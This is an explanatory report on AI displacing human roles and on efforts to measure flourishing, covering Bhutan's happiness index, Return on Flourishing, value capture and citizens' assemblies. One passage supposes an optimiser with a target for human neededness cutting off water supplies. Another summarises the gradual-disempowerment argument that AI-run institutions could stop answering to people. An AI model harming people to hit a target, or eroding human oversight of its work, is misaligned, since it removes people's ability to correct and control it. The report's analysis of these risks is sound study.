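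In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a society that has neglected a good can restore it by putting resources back. Here the machines' success is what makes the nurses unnecessary, so the only way to restore the nurses' contribution is to give up some of what the machines provide. The optimiser could leave 30 patients to human nurses, but those patients would get worse care unless the nurses were as good as the machine. Even if they were as good, the patients would need them only because the machine's care had been withheld. An optimiser with a strict target for how much people are needed could do much worse things, such as cutting off the water supply so that people had to carry buckets for one another.

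Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on how the outcome came about. Their subject is catastrophes caused by AI, but the definition is also useful for thinking about people's roles. If an objective counts only whether a sick man recovers, it gives the same score whether his daughter nursed him or a machine did. A designer could avoid this by treating the whole history as the outcome, including who did the nursing. The objective could then include the good of the daughter nursing her father, but a machine still couldn't provide that good by nursing him itself, however well it did so.

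A society that succeeds on health, justice, equality and education can still leave room for things that others want particular people to do, such as Ingrid reading to her son at bedtime. A machine could do the washing-up so that she has time for this, but she would have to do the reading herself.

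## Proposals to add flourishing to the targets

If a government neglects something because it isn't a target, the obvious remedy is to make it one. Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom with fewer than 800,000 people, has probably gone furthest with this. In the 1970s its king said that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross national product, and under its 2008 constitution the state must promote the conditions for it.

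### Bhutan's index

Researchers at the Centre for Bhutan Studies calculate the Gross National Happiness index from household interviews. It has nine equally weighted domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, living standards, time use, community vitality, culture, good governance and ecology. The domains contain 33 indicators, and the researchers decide how much is enough for each one. A person with enough income passes that indicator, and any income above that level doesn't raise their score.

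Anyone who passes indicators worth at least 66 percent of the total counts as happy. The index also gives some credit for what everybody else has:

index = 1 − (share of people not yet happy × average share of indicators they lack)

In 2010, 59.1 percent of Bhutanese counted as not yet happy, and this group lacked, on average, 43.4 percent of the weighted indicators. Multiplying the two shares and subtracting the result from 1 gives a Gross National Happiness Index of 0.74. By 2022 the index had risen to 0.78.

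Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index is much closer to a measure of flourishing than the HDI is, and it even covers volunteering. But a man passes its work indicator if he works no more than eight hours a day, so he passes even if he has nothing to do. He can also be dissatisfied with his life, have no close ties and take no part in festivals, and still count as happy. If he fails everything under psychological wellbeing, community and culture but passes the other six domains, he scores 66.7 percent, which is enough.

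Bhutan's 2022 labour survey put youth unemployment at nearly 29 percent, and many young people were leaving for Australia. The year was unusual because the pandemic had shut down tourism. Still, the index rose while a large share of young adults could not find work.

### Return on Flourishing

A more recent proposal adds meaning to the targets directly. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) want companies and governments to judge AI by whether it makes people's lives better. They score six dimensions of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Meaning and purpose come under "spiritual", which does not require religion. The flourishing score is the weighted sum of the six scores, with weights that add up to 1. Return on Flourishing is the change in the flourishing score divided by the resources spent to produce it.

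Ruan and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an invented company that brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers report less autonomy, less security and less meaning. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Ruan and colleagues would have the company redesign the jobs, for example by guaranteeing retraining and giving workers a say.

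Keyun Ruan also wrote a companion paper alone, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), which sets out the theory behind the score. Both papers appeared in August 2026, and nobody has tested either proposal. The companion paper leaves the formulas and numbers for later work.

Both papers define value by the difference a system makes to people, not the difference people make to one another. So if a machine took over a nurse's work, the loss of her role would show up mainly in what she said about the meaning of her life.

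### Minimum levels

A weighted sum lets a gain in one dimension make up for a loss in another. The invented scores below are out of 10, and all six dimensions have equal weight.

| Dimension | Now | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Emotional | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Financial | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Relational | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Spiritual, including meaning | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Planetary | 7 | 8 | 7 |
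| Weighted sum | 7.00 | 7.33 | 7.17 |

A government that maximised the sum would choose Plan A and leave people healthy, rich and without much sense of purpose. If it first ruled out any plan that took a dimension below 5, it would choose Plan B. (A geometric mean, which the HDI uses, would also favour Plan B, by 7.16 to 6.52.)

Ruan and colleagues include a rule of this kind. A project should go ahead only if its overall return is positive, no important dimension falls below an agreed minimum, no group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under reasonable changes in the weights, and no feasible alternative does better. In the companion paper, Ruan goes further and makes the separate scores the main result. The overall score only helps with a particular decision, and a breach of a minimum can rule out a project however high its total score.

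O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, defend a similar idea, which they call satisficing. They want an economy to meet several minimum levels at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pushing any single aim to the extreme. This would remove much of the pressure in the formal model of an incomplete list, where an optimiser always pursues a little more of whatever counts. But a good benefits only if it has its own minimum. Ruan names four especially important types of minimum, none of them for meaning or roles. They cover basic needs such as health and security, people's control over their own choices, fairness to minorities, and the planet.

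Adding a minimum for meaning would raise a problem that doesn't arise in the table, where Plan B is available. At a hospital where AI reads scans better than radiologists do, every plan that gives patients the best test may lower the radiologists' sense of meaning below 5. A strict minimum would then rule out a test that saves lives. The hospital could rank health above meaning, but then the minimum for meaning would have no effect when the two conflict.

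O'Neill and colleagues suggest that a government could stay above such a minimum by using the wealth from AI to guarantee everyone a job that society needs but markets undervalue, such as restoring wetlands or supporting people with mental illness. They also suggest reserving the work people enjoy for people. Lower Austria's scheme in Marienthal shows that a job guarantee can work while there are useful jobs to give out. Reserving work for people is harder to defend where a machine would do it better, because someone would get worse teaching or care.

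### When the score takes over

A meaning score might also damage what it measures. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how this happens. Someone has a value that is rich and subtle, or that she is still working out. An institution or a device gives her a simpler version, usually a number. She adopts it unchanged, and it comes to dominate her decisions.

His first example is a long European holiday that a relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it did not involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily total. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just the clearest guide they had.

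His main example is American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank them, some schools concentrated on research, others on corporate practice or on serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that afterwards most applicants wanted the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one that would take them. Even the HDI has had this effect. Its creators published it with a long report warning that it was a gross oversimplification, but governments largely ignored the report and competed for places in the ranking.

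Suppose a town asks people how worthwhile they find the things they do, and publishes the averages. Choir singers average nine and people who visit the elderly average six. A retired nurse has been visiting a bad-tempered old man for years, without quite knowing why it matters to her. After seeing the table, she stops visiting him and joins the choir, which raises the town's score but leaves him without a visitor. She would still say that she wants to do something worthwhile, but she now uses the table to decide what that is.

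Nguyen thinks a better question would not solve this, because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the place could say how big it was. Distant officials preferred acres, which are easier to count but a poorer guide to what the land is worth to anyone. Judging whether someone is needed takes similar local knowledge, since it depends on this particular old man and on who else might come.

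He does not think value capture is always wrong. People may gain more from a simple target than they lose, and someone who wears a Fitbit for three months and then asks whether she feels any better is still judging the target for herself. A town could review its survey in the same way. Ruan expects people to game any flourishing metric that becomes a target, and recommends changing the indicators regularly, auditing them and protecting qualitative evidence. These measures should catch much of the cheating, but not cases like the nurse's, which involved no cheating.

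### Meeting the target by changing people

A government could also raise reported meaning without giving anyone a better role. Huxley's Controllers could do it by conditioning babies, which would produce an extreme form of adaptive preference. A milder method would be to teach children in school to expect less from their lives, since people may then rate their lives higher. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who often attend religious services report more purpose than people who never do. If attendance causes the difference, a ministry could meet its target by getting more people to attend services.

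A government can also change who is left to answer a survey on flourishing. Bhutan's index includes an indicator for *driglam namzha*, the traditional code of dress and conduct. Around 1990, long before the index existed, the government enforced this code and tightened its citizenship rules, and about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were expelled. A national survey can only interview people who are still in the country, though nobody designed the index to hide what happened.

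Ruan's minimum for control over one's own choices is a partial answer, because it would forbid manipulation and protect people's right to leave or appeal. It would rule out Huxley's methods, but whether it would rule out the school's is less clear, since all education shapes what children want.

### Revising the list

Perhaps the list of targets should not be fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimiser with an incomplete list can ruin everything the list leaves out, but they also show that revising the list can prevent this. Although the list may never include everything people value, naming a few goods at a time is enough, provided that somebody changes them before the unlisted ones have fallen far and knows which goods are currently worth more than the resources they use.

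In the society with 100 units to divide among five goods, the value of each good is the square root of its amount. Suppose it has 36 units of health, 4 of needed roles and 20 each of justice, equality and education, for a total value of 21.42, and the government lists only health and roles as targets. If the optimiser leaves the other three goods alone, it will give health and roles 20 units each, and total value will reach its maximum of 22.36. If nothing protects the other three and nobody revises the list, health and roles will end up with 50 units each, the others will have none, and total value will fall to 14.14. A timely revision would put justice, equality and education back on the list.

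Somebody has to keep noticing what is missing from the targets. People might keep this role even if machines did everything else, because they would still have to decide what to ask the machines to build.

The members of a society could contribute to setting its aims in two ways. They might supply information about what they value, but a machine that knew them well enough could predict their answers, perhaps better than they could. Or they might supply authority. If members ought to choose their society's aims, correctly predicting their choice can't replace it, just as correctly predicting that a couple will marry doesn't marry them. The argument from authority is stronger because people would keep this role even if machines improved, though it holds only for those who think that choosing matters in itself.

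O'Neill and colleagues recommend that communities decide together what is "enough". They hope this would protect people from endless consumption. It would also give people a shared activity in which their decisions would affect their neighbours.

### How many people could take part?

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 gave its members a recognised part in something that affected the whole country, and others relied on them to do it properly. The 99 ordinary members and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. But only about one registered voter in 33,000 had a seat.

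Ireland would need about 540 such assemblies a year to give each of its 3.2 million voters one turn in 60 years of adult life, and each person would get perhaps a dozen weekends in a lifetime. Volunteers seem to benefit from as little as an hour a week. Giving every voter an hour a week would take nearly 12,000 assemblies a year, or one for every 270 or so voters, if each weekend took 12 hours. Most of them would have to discuss local matters, such as a park or a school, because a country doesn't have 12,000 aims to revise.

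Small assemblies do have the advantage that each member counts for more. In an assembly of 99, if 98 members are each equally likely to vote either way, there is about an 8 percent chance that they tie and the last member decides. With two million other voters, the chance is about 1 in 1,800, and it is practically nil if 51 percent of them lean towards one side. Members can also change one another's minds, which they can't easily do in a polling booth.

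The role is therefore substantial only for people who serve on small decision-making bodies. A chance of deciding a national question may make voting worthwhile, but it won't fill a person's life. The role also suits some people much better than others. Wanda Hagstrohm in *Player Piano* might have enjoyed helping to decide what her country was for, or she might have found it tedious.

### Institutions that no longer need people

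These sums assume that somebody carries out what the assembly decides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could stop being true as AI replaces people, even if no AI system ever rebels.

Governments and companies serve people partly because people can vote, sue or shop elsewhere, but also because states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. A ruler who mistreats everyone may face a strike or an army that refuses to shoot. If machines generate the tax revenue, do the office work and keep order, that pressure disappears, and people may have only their votes left. Companies that grow rich from AI could weaken those votes too, by using their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and his co-authors think each loss would make the next one harder to resist, until people could no longer reverse the process.

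This argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, and it doesn't establish how likely the outcome is. Oil states give it some support, since most Gulf monarchies collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government. Norway is a good counterexample. It has enormous oil revenues but remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. The comparison is limited, though, because the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it.

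If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, an assembly could keep meeting after anyone had to listen to it. Its members would still have a formal role, but they would be no more useful than the men around the hole in the road in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*.

If people keep the power to redirect or stop the machines, the role is more important than it first looks. Citizens who could overrule a bad decision would protect everyone even if they rarely had to, just as a lifeboat crew is useful on nights when nobody calls. But they would need to recognise the bad decision, and the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions they thought came from an AI show how hard that can be.

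### A framework for many utopias

All these proposals assume that a society should have one set of aims. Robert Nozick rejected that assumption in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubted that any one kind of community could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people can start any kind of community and join any that will accept them. A community's rules can be as strict as its members like, as long as anyone is free to leave.

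This would help people in this report who want different things. Golfers could live among golfers, and people who wanted to need one another could found a village that did without certain machines. The Old Order Amish in North America already do something similar. They restrict cars and mains electricity partly so that neighbours go on depending on one another, and most of their children choose to stay. They also buy goods from the outside world and use its hospitals, so they have kept both modern medicine and shared work such as barn-raising. But their children usually leave school at about 14, and families may shun baptised members who leave, so the Amish are less free to leave than Nozick would like.

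His framework has another problem, which matters more as machines improve. He introduces the framework with a thought experiment in which people can imagine new worlds and move to them. Each person has bargaining power because others are better off with her there, and she can leave if they treat her badly. If machines did everything useful, she would have no useful talents to offer another world. Communities might still want her as a friend, a goalkeeper or the tenth person at prayers, but someone whom nobody especially liked could be free to leave and still find no community that wanted her.

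*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revises the framework for a world with advanced AI. It distinguishes four possible futures by how well each community sustains its culture and how easily people and ideas can cross its borders.

| | Open borders | Closed borders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cultures | Many distinct communities, and people can move between them | Many distinct communities, and people are trapped in them |
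| Weak cultures | One culture spreads everywhere | Cultures decay, and nothing from outside revives them |

Ramsahoye wants strong cultures with open borders. He would protect people's freedom to leave, enter and found communities. But as Aaron Aggarwal explains in a section of the article, a community can defend itself against a powerful outside culture by closing its borders and filtering what its members read, and these measures also trap its members. A good outcome requires defences that block propaganda without trapping people, and Aggarwal says nobody yet knows whether such defences are possible.

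A right to leave also protects only people who are able to want to leave. Ramsahoye imagines states that use AI to produce citizens whose values already match the state's. These citizens would not want to leave, like the Epsilons in Huxley's *Brave New World*.

Revising a society's aims might give people a role, but his way of settling disputes between communities would take some of that role away. He suggests a parliament of AI representatives, each arguing for the values of one culture, because the discussions might be too complex for people. This might produce fairer compromises than human diplomats do. But if the machines deliberate, people contribute mainly the opinions that the machines represent. People would have more to do if they sat in the parliament themselves and used the machines as advisers, though the compromises might be worse.

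### A narrow target

In the essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy. They live as they please, choose among many cultures, and have nearly abolished war, pollution and the suffering of animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even this world might have only a small fraction of the value of the best future people could achieve.

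Their reason is that the value of a future may behave more like a product than a sum. If ten things matter and a society gets each of them 90 percent right, it achieves only about 35 percent of the possible value. If it gets nine perfectly right and the tenth almost entirely wrong, it achieves almost none. They compare a very good future to a small island that a ship is unlikely to reach unless somebody steers for it. The tenth thing might be how people treat conscious machines, or a mistake about wellbeing. For example, a civilisation that filled the world with blissful experiences would lose most of the possible value if knowledge and friendship also matter. Pursuing knowledge and friendship would be a similar mistake if only bliss matters.

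If roles are one of the ten goods, this argument implies that leaving them out is very serious. But it depends on multiplying the goods together, so that lacking any important one is enough to ruin the whole, and that is close to what someone worried about roles would need to prove. It also measures futures against the best possible one. Someone who cares about everyone having enough could accept the whole argument and still be very pleased with the common-sense utopia, though she would want to know whether people there relied on one another, which the description doesn't mention.

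MacAskill does not want to commit humanity to any one vision, because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He would aim for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive, and society makes its big decisions thoughtfully and keeps its options open. Such a society seems to offer plenty of work to people who want to help revise its aims, but he and Moorhouse count AI systems among its possible members. They say it might reach a near-best future with AI systems running it, if those systems arrived at the right moral view.
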